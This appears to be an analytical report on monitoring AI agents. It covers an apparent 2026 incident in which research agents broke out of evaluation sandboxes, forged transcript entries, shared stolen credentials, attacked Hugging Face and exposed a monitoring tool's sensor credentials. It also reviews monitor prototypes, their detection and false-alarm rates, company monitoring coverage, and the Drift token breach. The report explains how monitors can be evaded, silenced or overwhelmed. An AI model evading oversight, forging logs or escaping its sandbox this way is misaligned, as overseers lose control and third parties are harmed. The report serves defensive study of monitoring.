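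The agents also developed ways to forge transcript entries, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries. The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledge that more careful ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found forged entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if the company was describing other runs.

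At both companies, agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but rarely about how to hide from people. A monitoring agent is an automated check, so if a company had used one to monitor these agents, it should have expected them to try to get past it as persistently as they did with the imaginary scorer.

### The warnings that people had

On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert within a day of the agents gaining administrator rights. The responders correctly identified the run, the message board and the route into the network, but they let the run continue. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its plans for improvement suggest that they did not partly because this kind of behaviour didn't fit the usual categories of security incident or safety problem, and it was unclear who had the authority to pause a run.

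A rule requiring the on-call staff to stop the run, or a monitor with the power to stop it, would have made more difference than better detection. A more intelligent monitor would have sent its alert to the same staff. That alert might have made the danger clearer, for example by showing that agents in separate sandboxes were passing each other credentials, but the staff had already found the message board themselves.

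Detection failed later, when the agents rebuilt their message board, regained internet access and attacked another company over several days, apparently without setting off any alert at OpenAI. The alerts that did come, in June and on 19 July, were for network scans and unusual account activity, which conventional security software can recognise. OpenAI already used models to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research runs like these. It could have caught the agents' plans by reading their reasoning, which a language model can do better than fixed rules.

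According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort security signals and separate real threats from daily noise, and correlating those signals revealed the break-in. This is the incident's best evidence for automated monitoring, because this monitoring detected a real attack while it was under way. But the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The model sorted signals for people, who then shut the agents out, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that the model needed to be an agent.

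### The monitoring tool's credentials

On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored the passwords and keys for its research systems. The agents were apparently from a separate evaluation run and used a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. The secrets included the master keys to Artifactory and the sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, apparently the same tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier.

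A sensor is a small program that runs on each machine and sends a central system reports of what happens there. The sensor's credentials let the central system recognise which reports are genuine.

OpenAI's report does not say whether the agents used these credentials. It does describe what they did with some of their other access, such as opening part of the internal infrastructure to internet traffic. It mentions no false sensor reports and no attempt to switch sensors off. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about three hours after the agents read the secrets, which limited the time for misuse. It is fair to conclude that the monitor's identity was exposed, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

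The harm a thief could do with such credentials depends on the rights they carry, which OpenAI does not describe. If they only allow a sensor to send reports to the central system, a thief could report that a compromised machine is behaving normally, or send so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. If they also allow reading from that system, the thief could learn which actions attract notice. With administrative rights, the thief could change the rules, silence alerts or remove sensors. Some security products can also cut a machine off from the network or run commands on it, and an intruder with administrative rights could use these functions against the company. Sensor credentials usually carry fewer rights than an administrator's.

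A monitoring agent's credentials carry the same risks. Engineers can limit the damage by binding a token to the machine that received it, so a copy does not work on another machine.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that in the attack on Hugging Face, too, the agents relied mostly on exposed credentials once they could run code there. It recommends the old remedies of giving each program as few rights as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching how programs' accounts behave. A company that uses a monitor therefore has to watch the monitor's own account too, preferably from a system that the account cannot reach. OpenAI now says that companies should assume that models may attack the systems that control them.

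### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It bases this claim on tests run on three safeguards after the incident.

The first is the set of filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so a hacking filter should flag both an agent that follows the rules and one that breaks out. The result therefore doesn't show that the filters can tell the two apart. OpenAI had deliberately switched the filters off because it could not have measured the models' capabilities with them on. Wijk and colleagues did not test the filters but think they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

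OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, the rate with the instructions and harness from Codex could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the sparser instructions used for research models. If this result holds up, it is important for preventing attacks, but the experiments don't show whether a monitor would notice the attacks that remain.

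The third test is the most relevant to monitoring agents. Auto-review, Codex's model-based monitor, checks actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company does not say how many runs it tested, how it chose them or exactly what share of the dangerous actions would have been flagged. It also gives no false-positive rate.

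That last omission matters because OpenAI already knew that these runs contained an attack, whereas a live monitor has to find the bad runs among all the others. If it wrongly flagged one harmless agent in a hundred, 20,000 harmless agents would produce 200 false alarms, which staff would have to separate from the real alarms.

A record also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being flagged. In a live run, the reviewer would have blocked the action, which might have ended the attack early, since later parts depended on credentials and access that agents had already obtained. But the agent might instead have tried another route or tried to persuade the reviewer, and other agents might have learned from its attempts. The agents' behaviour towards the scorer they imagined makes this a serious possibility.

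Finally, OpenAI's test relies on the assumption that a flag leads to action. That holds for a reviewer that blocks actions by itself, but not for a monitor that alerts people, as the events of 27 June had already shown. The test is reasonable evidence that a model can recognise this kind of attack when shown one, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have stopped it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

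OpenAI's main change is to monitor chains of thought more widely. It says it has extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This judgement was also made in hindsight, and the company does not describe the test behind it.

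Relying on chains of thought is risky because models may become less open if they learn that monitors read their reasoning. In July, the agents were candid in their reasoning and did not seem interested in altering it, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a run automatically when nobody responds.

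This is probably the most useful of the promised changes, because a run would stop unless staff could show that the alert was false. On 27 June, when the alert was genuine, staff had to find a reason to stop the run. If the new rule had applied on 19 July, the run would have stopped by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. As with any fixed threshold for stopping, each false alarm that staff cannot quickly explain will interrupt an experiment, so they will be under pressure to explain alarms away.

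OpenAI is also making changes that do not rely on a model's judgement. It is restricting network access from its research systems, putting risky runs inside stronger sandboxes, and isolating or replacing shared services such as Artifactory. It is installing more sensors, setting traps that reveal an intruder, and building a tool that can halt every run of a given type at once. It also wants its controls to be independent, so that an agent that defeats one still faces the others. The limits on networks and shared services fit Anderson's condition that a monitor must check every access.

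OpenAI describes several of these measures as still in development, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of them.

### How investigators used AI to read the records

All the investigations depended on AI. Hugging Face gave more than 17,000 recorded events to agents, which reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. A company that uses an outside provider's model as its monitor could find that the model refuses to analyse an attack.

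OpenAI used models to review reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training that led to the research model. The evidence had been in its records before the intrusion, but OpenAI had not yet looked for it in this way.

The outside investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in the time they had, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large part of the data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable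 human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have covered the material at all in six days.

The investigators' agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a title that made it look like a routine diagnostic. The agent that analysed this did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first analyst might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

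GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, so the investigators were using a model to judge the conduct of its own copies. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed.

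## How well a monitoring agent detects attacks: the Sentinel prototype

OpenAI gave no false-positive rate when it ran Codex's reviewer over records of the July attack. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) measured both misses and false alarms in a prototype monitor they built. They ran it on a laptop and tested it on invented messages, but they published the counts, so a reader can work out how such a monitor would perform in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

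### How the Sentinel design works

The design is for groups of agents that read each other's posts in a shared conversation, so a hidden instruction or an invented fact can mislead all of them at once. Gosmar and Dahl gave the job of security to separate monitoring agents, called Sentinels, and to a Coordinator that governs them. They had considered making every agent responsible for its own security, but this would repeat the same work in each agent, protect some better than others, and limit each agent's view to its own part of the conversation.

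A Sentinel examines messages and the behaviour of the agents that send them. It can flag a message, refer it to a person and, in some placements, clean it up or block it. The Coordinator sets the rules and thresholds that the Sentinels apply, receives their reports and decides what to do about the sender. It can revoke an agent's access or quarantine the agent by cutting it off from the conversation.

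Suppose a company divides the invoice work among three agents, one that reads emails, one that checks supplier details and one that pays. If the email agent posts that a supplier has changed its bank account, a Sentinel would judge whether the message looks like an attack. The Coordinator would then decide whether to silence the email agent.

Quarantine in the prototype is fairly weak. The Coordinator keeps a record of quarantined senders, and the program that relays messages checks it and drops anything from those senders. The demonstration agents also check the record before they post. Gosmar and Dahl call this a soft control because it works only where the software checks the record.

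### Where to place the monitor

Gosmar and Dahl describe four placements, which differ in what the Sentinel can see and whether it can act before a message arrives:

| Placement | What the Sentinel sees | Can it block a message before delivery? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent (a "sidecar") | That agent's incoming and outgoing messages | Yes | The company needs one Sentinel per agent |
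| Gateway (a "proxy") | Everything that enters or leaves the shared conversation | Yes | It delays messages, and its failure can stop the whole system |
| Listener | A copy of every message | No | It can only react after delivery |
| Combination | Everything | Yes, at the gateway and beside agents | There are more parts to run, and some delay |

A listener can still prevent harm if the harm takes longer than the response. An alarm a minute after the false account number appears leaves plenty of time to cancel the payment if the company's bank sends payments once a day, but the money may already be gone if the bank pays instantly.

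Blocking also depends on agents having no way around the Sentinel. A message gateway can't stop an agent from contacting the bank directly, so the Sentinel has to sit at the enforcement point as well. The sidecar runs on the same machine as the agent it watches, so an agent that takes control of its machine, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, may be able to reach the Sentinel too.

The prototype only listens, so it could not have stopped any of the attacks it detected in the test from being delivered. Gosmar and Dahl did not measure how long the Coordinator takes to act on an alert.

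### The test on 1,000 messages

Gosmar and Dahl had the language model Grok 4.7 write 1,000 messages following their guidelines. Half were attacks: 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (false or unsupported claims, and prompts that invite them), 50 misuses of tools and 50 identity attacks. They deliberately included authorised data exports and discussions of security flaws in the harmless half, because a crude filter would mistake these for attacks.

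The Sentinel had three detectors. The first checked messages against four fixed text patterns. The second looked for behaviour such as sudden bursts or repeated probing, regardless of what the messages said. The third used a language model to give each message a risk score between 0 and 1 for each kind of attack, and the Sentinel flagged the message if any score reached a set threshold. Gosmar and Dahl tried two language models that are small by current standards, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, which have about 12 billion and 8 billion learned values.

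To compare the detectors, they used a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a monitor's flags that are real attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 only when a monitor catches every attack and raises no false alarms, and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. Gemma 4 flagged 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 0.838. It also flagged 57 harmless messages, so 419 of its 476 flags were correct, a precision of 0.880. Its F1 was 0.859.

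| Detectors | Attacks flagged (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.382 |
| Behavioural check | 28 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.000 | 0.106 |
| Rules and behavioural check | 158 | 50 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 0.838 | 0.114 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 4, rules and behavioural check | 419 | 84 | 0.838 | 0.168 | 0.835 |
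| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 0.434 | 0.022 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3, rules and behavioural check | 276 | 58 | 0.552 | 0.116 | 0.662 |

Adding the simpler detectors to Gemma 4 made the monitor worse. They found no attack that Gemma 4 had missed, and the rules added 27 false alarms. With Qwen3, they found 59 more attacks but added 47 false alarms. Any detector in these combinations could flag a message by itself, so the monitor's false alarms included those of every detector. Gosmar and Dahl also tried a cascade, in which only the two most precise rules could flag a message by themselves and the model decided everything else. With Gemma 4, the cascade produced the same 419 detections and 57 false alarms as the model alone, and the model would have had 89 fewer messages to process.

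The guidelines divided the attacks into easy, medium and hard. Gemma 4 found all 180 easy attacks, 146 of the 185 medium ones (79%) and 93 of the 135 hard ones (69%). Qwen3 found 73%, 28% and 26%. The rules found 130 easy attacks and nothing else, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the grading largely followed whether a message contained the wording the rules look for. The models' lower detection rates on harder attacks are more informative. A determined attacker is unlikely to send easy ones, so Gemma 4's overall recall of 84% may overstate how well it detects the attacks a company fears most.

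### How much the thresholds mattered

Much of the gap between the two models came from the thresholds, which Gosmar and Dahl had fixed before the test and used for both. Qwen3 tends to give lower scores than Gemma 4 to messages it rates as suspicious. To correct for this, they split the messages into two halves, found the threshold adjustment that gave each model its best F1 on one half, and applied it unchanged to the other.

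On that second half, Qwen3's recall rose from 0.397 to 0.689 and its F1 from 0.562 to 0.798, while its false-positive rate rose only from 0.016 to 0.041. Gemma 4 hardly changed, with F1 rising from 0.876 to 0.885.

A company that replaces its monitor's model but keeps the old thresholds could therefore lose a large share of its detections with no visible sign of a fault. Gosmar and Dahl advise calibrating each model on harmless and hostile traffic from the system it will monitor. Few companies have enough recorded attacks for that, so most would have to invent some, as Gosmar and Dahl did.

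### How far the results carry over

Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages, and each agreed with the intended label, attack or harmless, at least 98 times, so the labels are probably sound. It is less certain that the messages resemble real ones. A language model wrote them, so other language models may classify them more easily than they would attacks written by people. The difficult harmless messages, on the other hand, may make the false-positive rate higher than it would be on ordinary business traffic.

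Almost every message in the test also had no earlier conversation around it. OpenAI's agents worked together for days, and the plan was visible mainly when their messages were read together. Gosmar and Dahl give collusion between agents as one reason for a monitor to see the whole conversation, but they did not test for it.

Gosmar and Dahl ran the rules and the behavioural check, without a language model, on 100 longer conversations. The behavioural check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations and 25 of the 50 harmless ones. In all 25 false alarms, someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the check's output to the language model or the Coordinator as one piece of evidence. They have not tested whether this would remove the false alarms and keep the 40 detections.

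The messages were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could change tactics after being blocked, as the agents in the July incident probably would have.

### Identity attacks that the monitor found but misnamed

Gemma 4 flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks, such as a sender impersonating another agent. But it put only 8 in the right category. It classed 9 as data theft and most of the others as prompt injection.

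The mistake is harmless for a monitor that only blocks messages, since it would block the message under either category. It matters when the Coordinator uses the category to choose a response. After a prompt injection, it makes sense to quarantine the agent that read the hostile text, because that agent may now be following someone else's instructions. If a thief has copied the agent's credentials, the copy still works after the agent is quarantined, so the company has to revoke the credentials and issue new ones.

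If someone stole the email agent's token and used it to post a false account number, a Sentinel that reported prompt injection would lead the Coordinator to silence the real email agent, which had done nothing wrong. The thief could still try the token elsewhere. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a Sentinel needs a more reliable signal than this one before its categories can be used to choose between quarantine and revocation. Until then, it is safer to do both, or to have a person check how the sender logged in.

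This monitor also judges identity from the text of a message, so it has very little evidence of theft when a thief with a genuine token writes an ordinary request.

### Nine seconds a message

The case for monitoring agents starts from how fast agents act, and it assumes that an AI monitor can keep up. On a laptop with an Apple M5 processor, Gemma 4 took an average of 9.47 seconds to assess each message and Qwen3 took 5.60 seconds. The rules and the behavioural check each took less than a millisecond. Passing a message through one more agent adds about 7 milliseconds, according to a measurement Gosmar and Dahl cite, so nearly all the delay comes from running the model.

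At that speed, one laptop running Gemma 4 can check about 380 messages an hour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their second message board in about five days. A single laptop would have needed almost eight days to check them, even if they had been as short as the test messages.

More computers would clear the backlog, but each verdict would still take nine seconds. A listener would deliver its verdict nine seconds after the message arrives, while a gateway would delay every message by nine seconds, adding fifteen minutes to a task that needs a hundred exchanges between agents. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a local model is fast enough for listening but not for blocking live conversation.

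Data-centre hardware is much faster than a laptop, so these figures do not show that AI monitors are too slow in general. Nine seconds is also far less than the five and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed on 19 July. But a monitor's speed depends on the model, the hardware and how much text it reads, so a company has to measure it before relying on the monitor to block anything.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

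Half the messages in the test were attacks, and 88% of Gemma 4's alarms were correct. In ordinary traffic the second figure would be far lower. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack and that the monitor reads a million messages:

- There are 1,000 attacks. With a recall of 0.838, the monitor flags 838 and misses 162.
- There are 999,000 harmless messages. With a false-positive rate of 0.114, it flags about 113,900 of them.
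- It therefore raises about 114,700 alarms, of which 838 are real. That is one in 137.

The monitor is as accurate as before, but harmless messages now outnumber attacks so heavily that even a modest error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. A clerk who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year, to find the 838 attacks. The clerk would probably still overlook many of them, as Anthropic's testers did.

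The false-positive rate is uncertain. Gosmar and Dahl's 95% interval runs from 0.087 to 0.145, so between about one alarm in 105 and one in 174 would be real. Ordinary messages may also be easier to recognise as harmless than those in their test. But even at a tenth of the measured rate, only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

When attacks are this rare, the monitor with the higher F1 score on a balanced test can be the wrong choice. At its original thresholds, Qwen3 would catch 434 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 22,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 52 would be real. Qwen3 misses far more attacks than Gemma 4, but a company with few reviewers might stop more attacks with it, because they could get through its alarms. For half of Gemma 4's alarms to be real at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, less than a hundredth of the rate Gosmar and Dahl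 measured.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. The scan was deliberately broad, so the large number of flags doesn't mean the filter was poor. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at a minute each would have taken one person more than 75 working years, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about. This is a useful but weak check on recall, because nobody knows how many incidents there were to find.

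### Watcher: a fast filter and a stronger check

Companies already sell monitors that deal with both the delay and the false alarms by checking in stages. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety and sells monitoring software, introduced one of them, Watcher, in February (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Watcher checks the actions of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whereas the Sentinel prototype checks messages.

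Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes the part of the product that blocks actions before they run. An action goes through up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules approve or refuse it if they can. By default they approve actions that only read information. In Apollo's own traffic the rules settle 55% of actions.
2. A small, fast model scores the remaining actions from 1 for harmless to 10 for catastrophic. Apollo has set it to err on the side of caution, and it escalates about 6% of all actions.
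3. A larger model, which sees more of the session, makes the final decision on those.

About 60 of every 1,000 actions therefore reach the larger model, and Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one. When Watcher blocks an action, it either refuses it and gives the agent the reason, or shows an engineer the score with an explanation and asks for a decision, depending on the settings. Coding agents make hundreds of these actions in a session, so an engineer might see fewer than one interruption per session, which is few enough to review properly.

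The staging also saves time. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, having a single large model check every action would be too slow, but the rules and the small model clear most safe actions in under two seconds. Apollo estimates that monitoring adds 6–8% to the time of a coding session and 3–5% to its cost. By these estimates, a monitor can block a coding agent's actions without slowing the agent much.

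A staged check catches an attack only if every stage flags it. If the small model clears a harmful action, the larger one never checks it. If each model caught 95% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would catch only about 90%. This is why Apollo makes the small model cautious and accepts that it will send many harmless actions to the larger one.

Watcher also has "trailing" monitors, which periodically review a whole session in the background for problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent drifting away from its task. Because nobody is waiting for them, they can use slower and more capable models, but like a listener, they act too late to block the step that caused concern. They can add a suggestion to the agent's instructions, and Apollo says agents generally follow these suggestions.

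Apollo tested the blocking monitor on 1,965 actions from 900 sessions, which it made by inserting harmful behaviour into real coding sessions. Watcher caught 92.9% of the actions rated 8 to 10 for severity, including all of those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none of the harmless actions, rated 1 to 3. A cheaper version caught 88.4% and blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless actions.

These headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7. On Apollo's scale, a level 7 action, such as overwriting a team's shared code, is one that a careful user would want stopped even in low-stakes work. The default settings are supposed to block such actions, so the missing rates matter. Apollo also wrote the test, chose Watcher's models and thresholds to do well on it, and sells Watcher. Gosmar and Dahl, by contrast, tested their calibration on messages they had held back.

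Even if all 1,965 actions had been harmless, Watcher's result of no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms in a million harmless actions. The Sentinel prototype would raise about 75 times as many, but the two tests used different material, so they do not show that Watcher is 75 times better. Apollo does not report the most useful number, which is the share of Watcher's blocks in daily use that turned out to be justified.

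### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor the agents they use internally, mostly "offline", meaning a model reads the transcripts after the agents have acted. Some of what it flags goes to human reviewers. To limit the cost, developers often keep their most capable monitors for riskier activity, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

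A monitor cannot detect attacks in activity it does not read, so its coverage limits how well it works. OpenAI has reported that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. Even a small uncovered share of traffic can contain the most dangerous agents.

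Anthropic gave a more detailed breakdown in a risk report of 186 pages, which a security blogger summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company uses two monitors, one that reads only the model's output and another that also reads the prompt:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
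| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 cases a week to Anthropic's researchers, which is few enough for them to read carefully. But if the filter discards a real case, probably no one will ever see it.

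The blogger also describes an agent that started other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. None of these agents was monitored, and Anthropic learned of them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, after the fact. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. It also built a real-time check for evaluations, which looks for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has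 published no recall or false-positive rate for this check.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its training runs reliably detected around 90% of the "reward hacks" the company already knew about. Reward hacks are tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. METR, an outside organization, found however that basic jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack.

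*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published information how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring is. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only the obvious cases, a monitor could flag all of those and still miss every subtle one.

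GovAI asks companies to report what share of each kind of traffic they monitor, which Anthropic has since done in its August report. GovAI also asks what share of test attacks reach a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. The rates are of little use unless the test attacks resemble real ones.

These shares multiply, so good performance at one stage doesn't guarantee good performance overall. If a monitor reads 25% of the relevant actions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, only about 16% of harmful actions lead to a response. The 25% is Anthropic's figure for high-impact actions by coding agents, and the other percentages are invented. An attack that takes many steps is more likely to be noticed, because the monitor has a chance to catch it at each step.

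Human review can also fail. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of its training environments as open to cheating, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for when reviewers may dismiss a flag.

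## Stolen agent credentials: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

A monitor that is good at detecting attacks can still fail if a thief can log in as the monitor. In August 2025, intruders used credentials stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. Companies used Drift's chatbot to talk to website visitors and bring in sales, not as a monitor, but they connected it to their records in much the same way as they would connect a monitor. The stolen credentials let the intruders copy the data without tricking the chatbot's AI model.

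### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift kept their customer records in Salesforce, an online service, and gave Drift access to them through OAuth. This standard lets a program use an account on another service without the password. Salesforce issues the program a token, a string of characters that the program sends with each request.

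Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, reports that intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, found that the intruders had used GitHub credentials to search for more secrets and had copied secrets from the settings of Drift's software.

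In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders counted and copied records of accounts, users, sales and support cases, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other services, such as AWS. The researchers think the main aim was to collect these credentials.

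The usual figure for the breach, over 700 organisations, comes from Larsen, who told CyberScoop for *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of that many "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Nearly 40 companies had disclosed their involvement by the following month, when CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. That article counts Okta, which lost no data, among the 700, so the figure is better read as the number of companies exposed, not all of which had data stolen.

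### How three customers fared

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published the most detailed victim's account of the theft. According to Cloudflare (2025), an intruder first logged in to its Salesforce records at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next two days, the intruder counted records, studied how Cloudflare's staff handled support cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, the intruder returned from a different network address and copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Twenty-four seconds later, the intruder deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

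Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned on 23 August, six days after its data was stolen, that the breach affected it. It searched the stolen text and found 104 working credentials for its own services, which customers had presumably pasted into their support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and the intruders used it in the meantime. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company cancelled the token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point".

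Okta, which sells login and identity software, was unharmed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that someone tried to use its stolen Drift token, but Okta had configured Salesforce to accept that token only from a list of approved network addresses. This simple, fixed rule worked without anyone at Okta watching. It takes effort to set up because the company needs an accurate list of addresses from every supplier, and many online services don't offer the setting. The list also has to be narrow. The intruder's first login at Cloudflare came from an address at AWS, where Drift also ran, so a rule that trusted all of AWS would have let the intruder in.

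After the tokens were cancelled, the breach turned out to be wider than first reported. Salesloft had initially said that it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The researchers advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

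Attackers could also keep using any passwords and keys in the stolen data until each company replaced them. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) describes how attackers extorted Grubhub, a food delivery company, in January 2026, reportedly using data from the Drift thefts. When that report was published in February, Salesforce had restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but not to Drift.

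### What a monitor would share with Drift

A vendor that runs monitoring agents for many companies would be a similar target to Drift, most obviously because of its wide access. The intruders used one Drift connection to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Drift's systems also held the tokens of all its customers, and a Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. A monitoring vendor would also collect agents' logs, which may contain passwords and keys, as Cloudflare's support cases did.

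Drift also had standing permission. Once a customer had approved the connection, the token worked at any hour, without anyone approving what Drift read. A monitor needs standing permission too, because it could not watch agents overnight if a person had to log it in each time. A token can remain valid after a customer stops using the product, as Zscaler's token did.

Few people pay attention to what an automated connection does. Cloudflare and Zscaler learned of the thefts from their suppliers, and Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after the public warnings. Monitors routinely do the kind of heavy reading at odd hours that would be unusual for an employee, so staff would have even less reason to question it.

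The Drift intruders only read data, as far as the published accounts show. A thief could do more with a monitor's credentials if the monitor can also approve payments or stop agents. The exposure of OpenAI's monitoring credentials in July 2026 raised the same risk.

### Why a copied token works

Drift's customers relied on bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for these tokens, states that any party in possession of one can use it. The receiving service checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and carries the right permissions, but does not check who sent it.

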